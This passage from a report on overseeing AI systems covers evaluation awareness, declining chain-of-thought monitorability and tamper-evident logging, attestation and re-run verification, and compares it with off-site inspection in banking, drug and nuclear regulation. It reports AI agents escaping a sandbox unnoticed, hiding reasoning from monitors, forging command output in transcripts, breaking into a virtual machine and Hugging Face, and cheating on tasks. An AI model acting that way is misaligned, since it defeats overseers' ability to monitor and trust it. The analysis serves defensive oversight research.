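A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's hacking exercise in a simulation. The model often decided, for unsound reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence even when the model thought nothing was real. This seems right, since a deployed model could also mistake a real situation for a test.

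According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better in this exercise, but Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test. Black-box testing alone can't easily settle the question.

### The decline of visible reasoning

Evaluators have mostly relied on the chain of thought to find out whether a model suspected a test. In Apollo Research's May 2026 tests of GPT-5.5, the testers led the model to believe that high scores might stop its release. It still answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of samples its chain of thought showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, which made the good result less reassuring.

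This source of evidence is getting weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected in May.

The institute measured how much reasoning models can do without writing it down. Working this way, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the best earlier models. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

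Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they have trouble doing so throughout very long texts. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, and 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI gave no figures for how often it happens in real use.

In another experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alert in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

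The developers' own findings are similar. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents also wrote much less reasoning when told they were being monitored. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is difficult to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

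A developer can partly check whether its model recognises tests by comparing how often the model mentions being tested during tests and during real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for Beam and finds similar rates in most cases. It also notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Apollo Research's case for looking inside the model

A model may recognise a test without writing that down, so evaluators need another way to find out. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that they should look for signs of recognition in the model's internal computations. When Anthropic did this with its Mythos Preview model, it found unspoken awareness of a test in 6.5 per cent of cases, while the model mentioned it in 0.8 per cent. A newer method found signs of such awareness in 16 per cent.

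Evaluators could also change those computations. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to recognising tests, so that the model would treat the situation more like real use, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same controls as a company's own testers, as well as the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. Apollo tests models for a living and would benefit from this access, but readers don't need to trust Apollo to assess its argument. OpenAI has given Apollo Research and METR reasoning traces since GPT-5, but AISI's findings suggest that these traces will reveal less over time.

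The main objection to white-box access is security. According to Charnock and colleagues, a model's internal computations could reveal more than its word probabilities do, possibly even its weights. White-box work is also slower and takes more staff time, just when the company wants to release the model.

Another objection is that more realistic black-box tests might solve the problem more cheaply. Replays already come close to real traffic, and even without access to a model's internals, evaluators can use EvalDetectBench to find tests that are too obvious. For everyday malfunctions, black-box testing is probably the better use of money. White-box access is worth its cost for rare and dangerous acts, such as an agent sabotaging its own monitor, where black-box tests help less. Few real sessions contain a suitable opportunity for such acts, so evaluators have to invent the situations, and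 models are likely to recognise many of them as tests.

A white-box signal that seems to mean "this is a test" may partly mean something else, and suppressing it may change the model in other ways. Evaluators should therefore treat white-box results as one more piece of evidence and check whether they agree with the model's behaviour.

### White-box testing over a remote connection

Evaluators can do much of this work remotely. Charnock and colleagues describe connections that let evaluators use some white-box tools while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Apollo Research suggests isolated test environments but leaves the technical details to later research.

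How much a developer has to reveal depends on the tool. The developer could offer a switch that suppresses the model's recognition of tests, and return only the model's ordinary replies. If an evaluator ran 1,000 tests with the switch off and 1,000 with it on, a rise in failures from 5 to 40 would be a clear warning. Alternatively, the developer could return a single score for how strongly the model seemed to recognise each test. Both options would reveal far less than the full internal computations, but the evaluator would have to trust that the switch and the score worked as described.

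More demanding research, such as searching for signals nobody has identified yet, requires access to the model's full computations. If the model is closed, developers may insist that evaluators do this work on site. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that keep both sides' information secret, might eventually let evaluators do it remotely, but everyone would still have to be online at the same time.

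A remote evaluator also can't easily confirm which model is answering. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one.

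## Checking remotely that records and models are genuine

A remote overseer depends on what the other party sends. The transcripts may be incomplete, as they were at first in the Hugging Face investigation, and the model may differ from the one in use. The overseer therefore needs to know whether any records are altered or missing, and whether the stated model produced the output.

Technical methods can check remotely that records and models are genuine. Some are decades old and need little computing, while others still take minutes of computing to check a single answer.

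### Has anyone changed a record?

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing even one character gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly construct two different files with the same fingerprint. A company that sends an overseer a file's fingerprint therefore commits itself to the file's contents without revealing them.

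Suppose a company stores a million sessions a day:

1. It computes the fingerprint of every session.
2. It joins the fingerprints in pairs, takes the fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until only one is left. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree.
3. Every night it sends the overseer the final fingerprint and the number of sessions.
4. The overseer later picks 300 session numbers at random. The company must send those sessions, each with the 20 other fingerprints that connect it to the final one.
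5. The overseer recalculates the final fingerprint from each session. If the company has altered the session, the result will not match.

Twenty fingerprints are enough because a million sessions need only 20 rounds of pairing. They add 640 bytes to each session.

Suppose the company alters 1 per cent of the sessions after sending the fingerprint and destroys the originals. By the same formula as for random reading, the chance that 300 picks include at least one altered session is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. That chance depends heavily on the share of sessions altered, but hardly at all on whether the company stores a million sessions or a billion. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, calculates that 300 checks would catch a 0.1 per cent alteration only 26 per cent of the time, and that reaching 95 per cent would take 3,000 checks.

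If the company changes one session in the million, a random sample of 300 has a 0.03 per cent chance of including it. But an overseer who knows which session matters can ask for it by number. If a victim reports a break-in at a certain hour, for example, the overseer can request every session from that hour, and any alteration will show.

Tamper-evident logging is well tested, and its proofs are small. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which a log of 80 million events needs a proof of only 3 kilobytes, and notes that a similar public system already protects billions of website security certificates. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) treats tamper-evident logs as established technology and claims novelty only for applying them to decisions about what an AI system may do.

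The company can still edit records before it commits to them, and if it fingerprints them nightly, it has up to a day to do so. *Mandato* (2026) shortens this period by including the previous record's fingerprint in each new record, so changing one record alters every later fingerprint. An outside service periodically seals and timestamps a batch of records. But *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that such chains protect only the entries made before an attacker takes over the machine.

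An AI company's overseer should hold the fingerprints itself, so that it doesn't have to rely on trusting the company. Amazon's cloud service, for example, offers its customers a log with integrity checks, but *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that these rely on trusting Amazon, which is no help in a dispute with Amazon. If there are several overseers, they should compare the fingerprints they received, so that the company can't show each of them a different log.

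Opening 300 sessions would expose customers' conversations. Cankaya's design keeps the sessions in the company's building, where a sealed-off computer opens the chosen records, checks them and sends out little more than a pass or a fail.

A failed check doesn't prove fraud, because a faulty chip or a software bug can also change a record. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch. Cankaya also borrows a rule from cryptography that cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. A penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough if the chance of detection is 95 per cent, but it would have to be more than 3,000 times the gain if the chance were 0.03 per cent.

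### Are any records missing?

Once the company has committed to a fingerprint of a million session records, it can't remove one without detection. But the fingerprint doesn't show whether a record was true when the company stored it. The July agents forged the output of some of their commands before it reached their transcripts, so the fingerprints would have matched even if OpenAI had committed to those transcripts every night.

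Committing to the records also doesn't help with sessions that the company never recorded. If staff ran 1,000 sessions on a server with logging switched off, the company could commit to the records of its other million sessions and pass every check. An overseer who read all million would still not know about the other 1,000.

To find unrecorded use, the overseer needs a second source of information. A customer's bills or its own copies of conversations may be enough to check one account. For a whole data centre, Cankaya proposes network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. The taps would take fingerprints of everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers and send only those fingerprints to the overseer. The company would then have to account for the traffic and explain any data that matched no recorded session.

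The overseer could also compare the recorded work with what the machines can do. Suppose a group of servers can produce 10 billion tokens a day and the records account for 7 billion. If power meters show that the servers stood idle about 30 per cent of the time, the figures agree. If the meters show them working all day, the overseer should ask what else they were doing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes such sensors as noisy and coarse, but adds that their coarseness makes them less likely to leak trade secrets.

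Parts of this equipment already exist. Cankaya cites the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, which used 60 devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic. But nobody has shown that a complete system of taps works in an AI data centre whose owner is trying to evade it. Cankaya thinks a complete system would have to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent, to be acceptable.

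### Hardware attestation and secure enclaves

Complete, unaltered records don't show which model wrote the answers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, warn that a developer has an incentive to give evaluators one version and customers another, because the safest version may not be the most useful. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that discloses nothing about the model. The overseer then needs evidence that the running model is the one with that identifier.

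Hardware attestation can supply this:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each processor and lets anyone check signatures made with it.
2. The processor takes a fingerprint of the software and the model as it loads them.
3. The overseer sends a random number, so that the company can't reuse an old answer.
4. The processor signs the fingerprint and the number together. The overseer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version.

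Attestation usually works with a secure enclave, whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how a public agency could use an enclave to score funding applications. An outsider could check that the enclave had loaded the approved model, scoring guide and prompt, that it had scored the file the applicant submitted, and that nobody had changed the score afterwards. A hospital could get the same evidence for each discharge letter, but would not learn from it whether the dose in the letter was right.

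*Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, from the Agentic AI Foundation, describes a scheme in which the customer runs the model on its own machines but can use the confidential weights only after those machines have attested that they are running approved software. This could be particularly useful to a developer whose engineers have left the customer's site. If the approved software includes the developer's misuse classifier, a customer that removed it would fail the check, and the developer would not need to see any prompts. But if the customer has to renew its authorisation regularly, the developer also gains a kind of off switch, which is what the Pentagon feared from Anthropic.

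On an air-gapped network, someone could carry the random number in and the signed reply out. Both are short and contain nothing about what users are doing, so an official could approve releasing them far more easily than releasing transcripts.

Attestation has three main weaknesses. The overseer must trust the chip's manufacturer and the way it protects its keys. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, present systems offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and the customer or company under examination usually has the machine in its own building. Finally, a fingerprint taken as the software loads doesn't show what happens to it later. The July agents broke into the virtual machine around them while it was running, so a fingerprint taken at the start would probably still have matched. The software that keeps the records has to run somewhere the agents can't reach.

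The technology is commercially available but not yet practical for every model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative states that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support it at a limited scale and that it is suitable for computations of low sensitivity. According to the workshop report, it is typically impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. Developers are interested partly for their own protection. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces a paper, written with the AI security company Irregular, on using such tools to secure Anthropic's model weights and its users' data.

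In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which manages open-source projects, took over TRACE, a common format for hardware-signed records of what an AI agent ran, which rules applied and which tools it used. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE's software library in ten weeks. That shows interest among programmers, but not how many deployed agents produce such records. OPAQUE, which developed TRACE, sells the underlying technology. Its chief executive's promise that users can "prove what they actually did" is too strong, because the records are reliable only if both the chip and the recording software are sound.

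### Running the model again

An overseer who doesn't trust the company's hardware could rerun a stored prompt on a trusted copy of the model and check whether the answer matches the stored one. But an honest company will often fail this test. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of chip and on how many other users' requests the server is handling at the time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the same model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, on settings meant to remove all randomness, and produced 80 different answers.

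One solution is to make the computation produce identical results every time. *EigenAI* (2026) does this so that any difference between two runs, even in a single bit, counts as evidence that someone has deviated. *LLM-42* (2026) lets the server generate text as usual, checks it with a second, consistent calculation, and goes back to correct any mismatch. Cankaya argues that companies could keep serving users as they do now if they recorded the hardware, the software, the exact weights, how they split the model across chips, and how many requests each chip was processing together. The overseer could then reproduce the rounding. Of these, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment.

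Karvonen and colleagues instead accept small differences and check whether they are larger than they should be. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a score, and the server adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number, called a seed, so a checker who knows the seed can recreate it exactly.

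Suppose a model gives "daily" a score of 5.0 and "twice" a score of 4.8, and the noise adds 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 5.3 and 5.7, so the model writes "twice". The checker's computer rounds slightly differently and gets 5.31 and 5.69, but it also picks "twice", so the checker records a gap of zero. If the company had claimed that the model wrote "daily", the checker would record a gap of 0.38. One gap of that size means little, so the checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares that average with the average from trusted machines.

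The checker can feed the finished answer into the model all at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it. When machines run the model as claimed, more than 98 per cent of tokens match exactly.

The researchers tested this on three open models with about 8 to 30 billion parameters. One common way to cut costs is to store a model's weights less precisely. The method detected a severe version of this, 4 bits per weight, almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting a milder saving in the model's working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For the largest model, the method could not reliably detect a small increase in the randomness of the answers when the honest comparison group included different types of chip. A few thousand tokens were enough to detect it when the checker used the same setup as the company.

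This kind of check can also catch malfunctions even if no one knows the right answers. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that chose 1 per cent of tokens wrongly, and the method detected it in most settings. The method might have given Anthropic an earlier warning of Claude's faults in August 2025.

The main obstacle for outsiders is needing the model's weights. Anyone can check a company that hosts an open model, and the researchers did so with several providers of Llama 3.1. For a closed model, the re-run must happen inside the developer's building or in an enclave. Cankaya recommends never giving the machine that repeats the work the company's claimed answer, so that it can't copy it.

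Anthropic publicly committed to developing a check of this general kind and now has a prototype running on its production service. The prototype checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic and found one extremely rare and harmless error. Outside overseers would still need access to the results and a way to confirm that the check was run honestly.

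### Comparing answers with a reference model

Sometimes the overseer can't get the seed or the weights. Karvonen and colleagues describe an earlier method, Model Equality Testing, that needs only answers. The overseer sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects many answers from each, and measures how much the two collections differ. If the difference is larger than chance would normally produce between two batches from the same model, the service is probably running something else.

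During testing before release, an evaluator with black-box access could save a few thousand answers from the version it examined, then send the same prompts to the public service months later and compare the answers. A mismatch might have an innocent cause, such as new instructions or a new filter, but the developer would at least have to explain it.

Karvonen and colleagues report that Moonshot AI, the developer of the open model Kimi K2, checked companies hosting the model and found that some matched the reference only 61 to 72 per cent of the time on a rough measure of tool use.

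Without the seed, a dishonest company has more room to cheat because many different answers are plausible. The researchers showed this with a simple test that measures how unlikely each token is under the reference model. They ran a compressed model and adjusted its randomness until its tokens were, on average, as unlikely as the genuine model's. The simple test then did little better than guessing, while the check with a shared seed still worked. Even when the company has made an honest mistake, the simple test can need five to ten times as much text as the shared-seed check to detect it.

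### Proofs of computation

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, consider an ordinary client who can't confirm that the intended model produced an answer and lacks the resources to run a large model to find out. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle solve this. The company first commits to its weights with a fingerprint. For each answer, it then produces a mathematical proof that a model with those weights turned this input into this output. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights, and the overseer doesn't have to trust the company's chips or any inspector.

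The difficulty is that the proofs take a long time to compute. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that needs about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. For another system, zkLLM, they treat 803 seconds as the time per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, which would mean 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. But Cankaya states that the 803 seconds covered 2,048 tokens at once. The time for processing tokens together is more relevant to checking a finished answer, since a model can process the whole text in one pass. At that rate, one chip could prove 300 such answers in a little under three days.

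Proofs may already be practical for a random sample of a small model's answers, but they are still far too slow to accompany every answer from a large one. They also work with whole numbers and don't exactly reproduce the rounding of AI chips. Standard proof systems hide the model's weights but reveal its architecture, which developers treat as a trade secret. Anchuri and colleagues propose proofs that need less computation. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that researchers have narrowed the speed gap over the past two years, and that proving a frontier model's answers as it gives them is becoming plausible for the coming years.

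None of these checks shows that an answer is correct or harmless. Proof that the approved model wrote a discharge letter would still be valid if the letter listed ten times the right dose of a drug.

### Hiding the tests from the developer and the model from the evaluator

Developers want to protect their weights and methods. Evaluators also have reasons to hide their questions. They need to keep the questions out of the next model's training data, and questions about cyberattacks or weapons may be dangerous to reveal. Some could be classified.

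Bucknall and colleagues define a mutual privacy problem as one in which the evaluator and the developer each need information that the other wants to keep private. They argue that existing arrangements neglect the evaluator's privacy in particular. In their example, the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test gave OpenAI's o3 model the "semi-private" version and held back their fully private questions because the model was available only through OpenAI's service.

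An enclave could protect both sides:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the program that will run the test and on what it may report.
2. Each checks by attestation that the enclave is running exactly that program.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and erases the rest.

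Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the same fingerprint could also confirm that the evaluated model is the deployed one. At the AViD workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, presented a way to run audits without sharing the model or the test questions. The workshop report gives no results from a frontier model, and the limited memory of current enclaves would make such a trial difficult.

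In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) would prefer evaluators to work on site but considered this unfeasible at the time. They recommend enclaves for remote work. They also recommend confidentiality agreements and other legal safeguards, because an enclave can't stop an authorised person from misusing what they are allowed to see.

An evaluator can learn less from an unexpected result when the two sides hide more from each other. An evaluator who received only a score from an enclave would have missed the cheating that METR's reviewers found in GPT-5.4's work. The two sides could let an AI system inside the enclave read the transcripts and answer a few agreed questions. Cankaya describes a protocol, Agentic Witnessing, in which an AI auditor reads private files and may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". This keeps the files private,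 but they might contain text written to manipulate the auditor, and the evaluator couldn't read them to check.

### What treaty proposals still leave to people

The most demanding plans for remote checking come from researchers who want countries to be able to verify agreements on AI. These researchers usually assume that the party being checked is a government with excellent hackers and a strong reason to cheat. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists four routes to verification: software, hardware, audits by people and protection for whistleblowers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification, three of which rely on people.

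| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | What each chip ran | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and some chips would need replacing |
| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Computing that the declared work doesn't account for | Researchers still have technical problems to solve |
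| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | They depend on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and plans | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

People are still necessary partly because the technical layers aren't ready. Baker and colleagues think that evaders could probably get around these layers until researchers make substantial progress, but that whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation. Scher and Thiergart similarly concluded in 2024 that most technical methods needed years of development, but that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Little had changed by 1 December 2026, when David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, wrote in the forum post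 *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

Better software won't remove every need for on-site access. A chip can attest to what it is running, but it can't reveal a second, undeclared data centre. Someone also has to check that the monitoring equipment is connected to the right cables. Cankaya's system is otherwise designed to need as little trust as possible, but Cankaya still wants continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre, what they touch and how the taps are cabled, with occasional inspections of the equipment. Otherwise the owner could run another cable around the tap. Seals and cameras help, but Cankaya doubts that they can give full assurance against a very capable opponent in the near future, if ever.

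The two sides also cannot simply agree on a chip that both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing its chemical composition in a few places, without altering the circuit's layout. This is almost impossible to see, even with an electron microscope. In Cankaya's design, each side therefore brings its own computers, and a result is released only if the computers agree. The two sides jointly inspect only simple parts, such as the glass fibres that split a signal.

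Inspectors also need technical tools. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a person standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing. An inspector can confirm that a tap is attached to the cable and that nobody has opened the cabinet, and the tap can then record the data passing through the cable.

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective for checking a wide range of claims, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. The second view seems better supported, because events such as the dismissals at OpenAI can make staff reluctant to talk.

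Inspectors also see things they were not sent to see. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, when instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They disagreed partly because each visit was also a chance to spy. The treaty they signed did not ban underground tests.

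A regulator overseeing a company has an easier task than rival states checking each other. It can demand documents, fine the company and protect its witnesses, and the company usually can't manufacture its own chips. Checks strong enough for rival states would be close to what auditors need for AAL-4, the level at which they could rule out deception about anything important. For most purposes, a regulator could begin with nightly fingerprints, which need no new hardware, and send someone to the site only to check whether the logging covers every server.

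## What happened when other industries moved inspectors off site

No published study has compared the same AI deployment with and without people on site. The AI incidents of 2026 are single cases, so they can't show what would have happened without investigators on site.

Other industries have better evidence about off-site monitoring. Bank supervisors have closed local offices, a pandemic kept drug inspectors from travelling, and nuclear inspectors have long combined cameras with visits. The bank supervisors left for reasons that had little to do with the banks they watched, so researchers can separate the effect of their absence from other causes.

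### Savings banks that lost their supervisors

In September 1983, the regional body that supervised savings and loan associations (banks that mainly lent money for homes) in five US states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Most of its supervisors resigned rather than move. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that 37 of the supervision division's 48 employees left. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and they had to cover almost 500 institutions. Supervision took about two years to return to normal.

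The move happened because the region's leaders wanted better transport links and Texas politicians had lobbied for it since the 1950s, not because the banks were in trouble. Kandrac and Schlusche could therefore compare the district's federally chartered savings banks with those elsewhere, which followed the same rules but kept their supervisors. By the end of 1985, the district's banks had increased the share of their assets in risky property investments by over 7 percentage points more than the others had. They also grew 15 to 21 per cent faster on average.

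The accounts these banks filed gave little warning. Their reported capital, which absorbs losses, rose by 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of assets relative to other savings banks. But they had inflated it with items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without those items, their capital had fallen by about 1 per cent of assets. An official in Washington who read only the reported figure would have thought the banks were becoming safer.

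Kandrac and Schlusche roughly estimate that the loss of supervision caused 24 additional failures, which cost the government's deposit insurer about $5.4 billion. They also tested other explanations, such as the falling oil prices that hurt parts of the district. Savings banks in Arkansas, which produced little oil, still took more risks than those in neighbouring Missouri. Similar commercial banks in the district, which had a different supervisor, did not take more risks.

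In early 1986, other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six-week effort, and the additional risk-taking stopped. The visitors had no informal knowledge of the banks, so a large enough team can apparently help curb risk-taking without it.

The study shows what happens when supervision nearly disappears, which is a more drastic change than moving it further away. The comparison fits a developer that withdraws its engineers from a customer and assigns nobody to read the records, but it is much weaker for one that moves those engineers to a remote monitoring team.

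### Supervisors who moved further away

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US banks with national charters, is a closer comparison. It has more than 60 field offices. When it closes a small one, a larger office nearby takes over its banks. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2017) used three decades of office openings and closures to study the effect.

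After a closure, the affected banks' ratio of capital to assets fell by about 3.7 per cent relative to other banks in the same metropolitan area, which would take a ratio of 8 per cent down to about 7.7 per cent. The banks also paid 10 per cent more in dividends and failed more often two to three years later. State-chartered banks in the same places showed no such change.

The OCC's headquarters could see the falling ratios in the banks' regular reports. *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) suggests that nearby supervisors collect "soft information", which accounts capture poorly. Local supervisors can also make a bank hold more capital than the legal minimum, which is presumably easier to justify when they know the bank well. Better information technology did not remove the problem, since the effect was about as large late in the period as early on.

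The evidence that distance itself caused the change is weaker. If it did, the effect should grow with the added driving time to the new office. Gopalan and colleagues find this pattern for some groups of banks, but no statistically clear link across all banks combined.

Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, examined closures by three federal regulators between 2002 and 2013. Affected banks increased their lending by 6 to 10 per cent and moved towards riskier loans. They took more risk when their new supervising office was further away. They also set aside less money for bad loans, and set it aside later. Banks that had lost their local office before the 2008–09 financial crisis were more likely to fail during it.

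AI overseers have one advantage over these supervisors because a transcript can record each action a model took, while a bank's accounts are a summary that the bank prepares. An overseer with complete transcripts needs less soft information about the model. But transcripts don't show whether managers ignore warnings or staff skip checks to meet a deadline.

The banking results therefore apply more directly to the people who run an AI system than to the system itself. A hospital's model won't make more dosing errors just because the developer's engineer has left, but the hospital might cut the pharmacists' weekly checks from 200 letters to 50 if nobody is likely to ask about them.

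### Drug factories inspected by email and video

In March 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped most inspections of drug factories. It made three foreign inspections between then and the end of September, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the two previous years. These figures come from *Drug Safety*, Denigan-Macauley's (2021) testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

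The FDA asked companies for records instead of inspecting them on site, and completed nearly 600 such reviews in the 2021 fiscal year. According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), companies often didn't understand what the FDA wanted, so some sent huge numbers of documents and others sent the wrong ones. All six industry groups that GAO interviewed thought a live conversation would have made the reviews more efficient. But the FDA could require companies to provide records, not to join a call, so adding a call would have made a compulsory review voluntary. A contract for remote oversight of an AI system could avoid this problem by giving the overseer the right to demand both records and calls.

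The FDA also tried live video, but used it for only nine evaluations in three years. Thick walls and machinery interfered with the wireless signal, and staff in the United States had to work through the night to match factory hours in Asia. Factory employees controlled the camera, so investigators could not tell whether they were getting a complete view. The FDA can take action against a company that refuses to let an on-site investigator photograph a machine, but it could do nothing if a company refused to point the video camera at one.

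All ten current and former investigators GAO interviewed preferred to inspect in person, except in limited circumstances such as reviewing a drug application from a factory with a good record. Remote reviews also took about as long as in-person inspections, not counting travel.

The FDA had more success with testing the drugs themselves. Between March and December 2020 it placed 64 foreign factories on import alert, which allows officials to detain their products at the border. Denigan-Macauley gives the reasons:

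- **Product samples:** 54 alerts.
- **Records requests:** 9 alerts, for refusing to send records or for problems the records revealed.
- **Another regulator's inspection report:** 1 alert.

The FDA chose where to use each method, so these numbers can't be used to rank them. They do show that testing a product can justify action without a visit. A test can find methanol in a bottle of hand sanitiser, but it can't confirm that the factory follows the procedures that would keep the next batch clean. Tests of a running model have the same limitation, since a good result is little evidence of how the developer will check its next update.

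The FDA still doesn't accept records reviews as a substitute for routine inspections of factories whose drugs are on sale. It uses them to decide which factories to visit, prepare for visits and investigate particular dangers. In 2022 and 2023, for example, contaminated liquid medicines were linked to more than 300 deaths abroad, mostly of young children, and the FDA sent about 170 requests to manufacturers to find out whether they were testing for the contaminants.

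Drug regulators have also tried inspections in which one country's regulator visits the factory while others take part by video. AI regulators could do the same, so that a single team on site could answer questions for several countries. The FDA accepts many European inspection reports in place of its own visits, and used almost 200 in fiscal year 2023.

GAO relied largely on what officials, investigators and companies told it about remote reviews. It did not measure how many defects those reviews missed, so its reports are weaker evidence than the banking studies. Some of the difficulties also matter less for AI. An overseer can query a model remotely without warning and without anyone on site to hold a camera. By contrast, the FDA usually gave foreign factories about 12 weeks' notice when inspectors travelled from the United States, which may have given the factories time to fix or hide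 problems.

Both fields have the problem that the party being inspected can choose what the overseer sees. A company that selects which transcripts investigators read, as OpenAI at first did for the Hugging Face investigators, has much the same control as an employee who points the camera during a remote inspection.

AI overseers also have to work much faster than the FDA, which gives priority to factories it has not inspected for five years. OpenAI's agents set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face within about a week. Even monthly visits could have missed the whole episode, while continuous remote monitoring could have caught it.

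### Cameras and seals at nuclear sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. It relies on remote equipment more than the bank supervisors or the FDA did. Its inspectors put seals on containers and equipment, so they can later tell whether anyone has opened them. Its cameras take still pictures at intervals, which saves battery power and makes the images easier to analyse.

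Still pictures are enough in a storage hall because the material is hard to move. Gabor Hadfi, who heads the IAEA's surveillance team, explains in an agency article that if moving it requires a crane, even infrequent pictures can reveal suspicious activity. Software picks out the images that contain movement, and inspectors compare them with what the facility reported. The cameras can't detect radiation, so the agency also installs detectors that run unattended.

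The table compares figures for 2018 from the American Nuclear Society with IAEA figures for 2023.

| | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities monitored remotely | 137 | 165 |
| Surveillance cameras | 1,563 | 1,376 |
| Verifications in the field | 3,011 | 3,136 |
| Days in the field | 13,612 | 14,302 |

The number of facilities that sent data remotely rose by a fifth, but inspectors also spent 5 per cent more days in the field. Remote monitoring may still have saved some visits, because the agency's workload has grown, but the agency has not used it to reduce inspectors' total time in the field.

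Inspectors also go to places where the agency has no equipment. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* describes a power called complementary access, which lets them enter a location within 24 hours, and sometimes within two hours. They used it 183 times in 2018.

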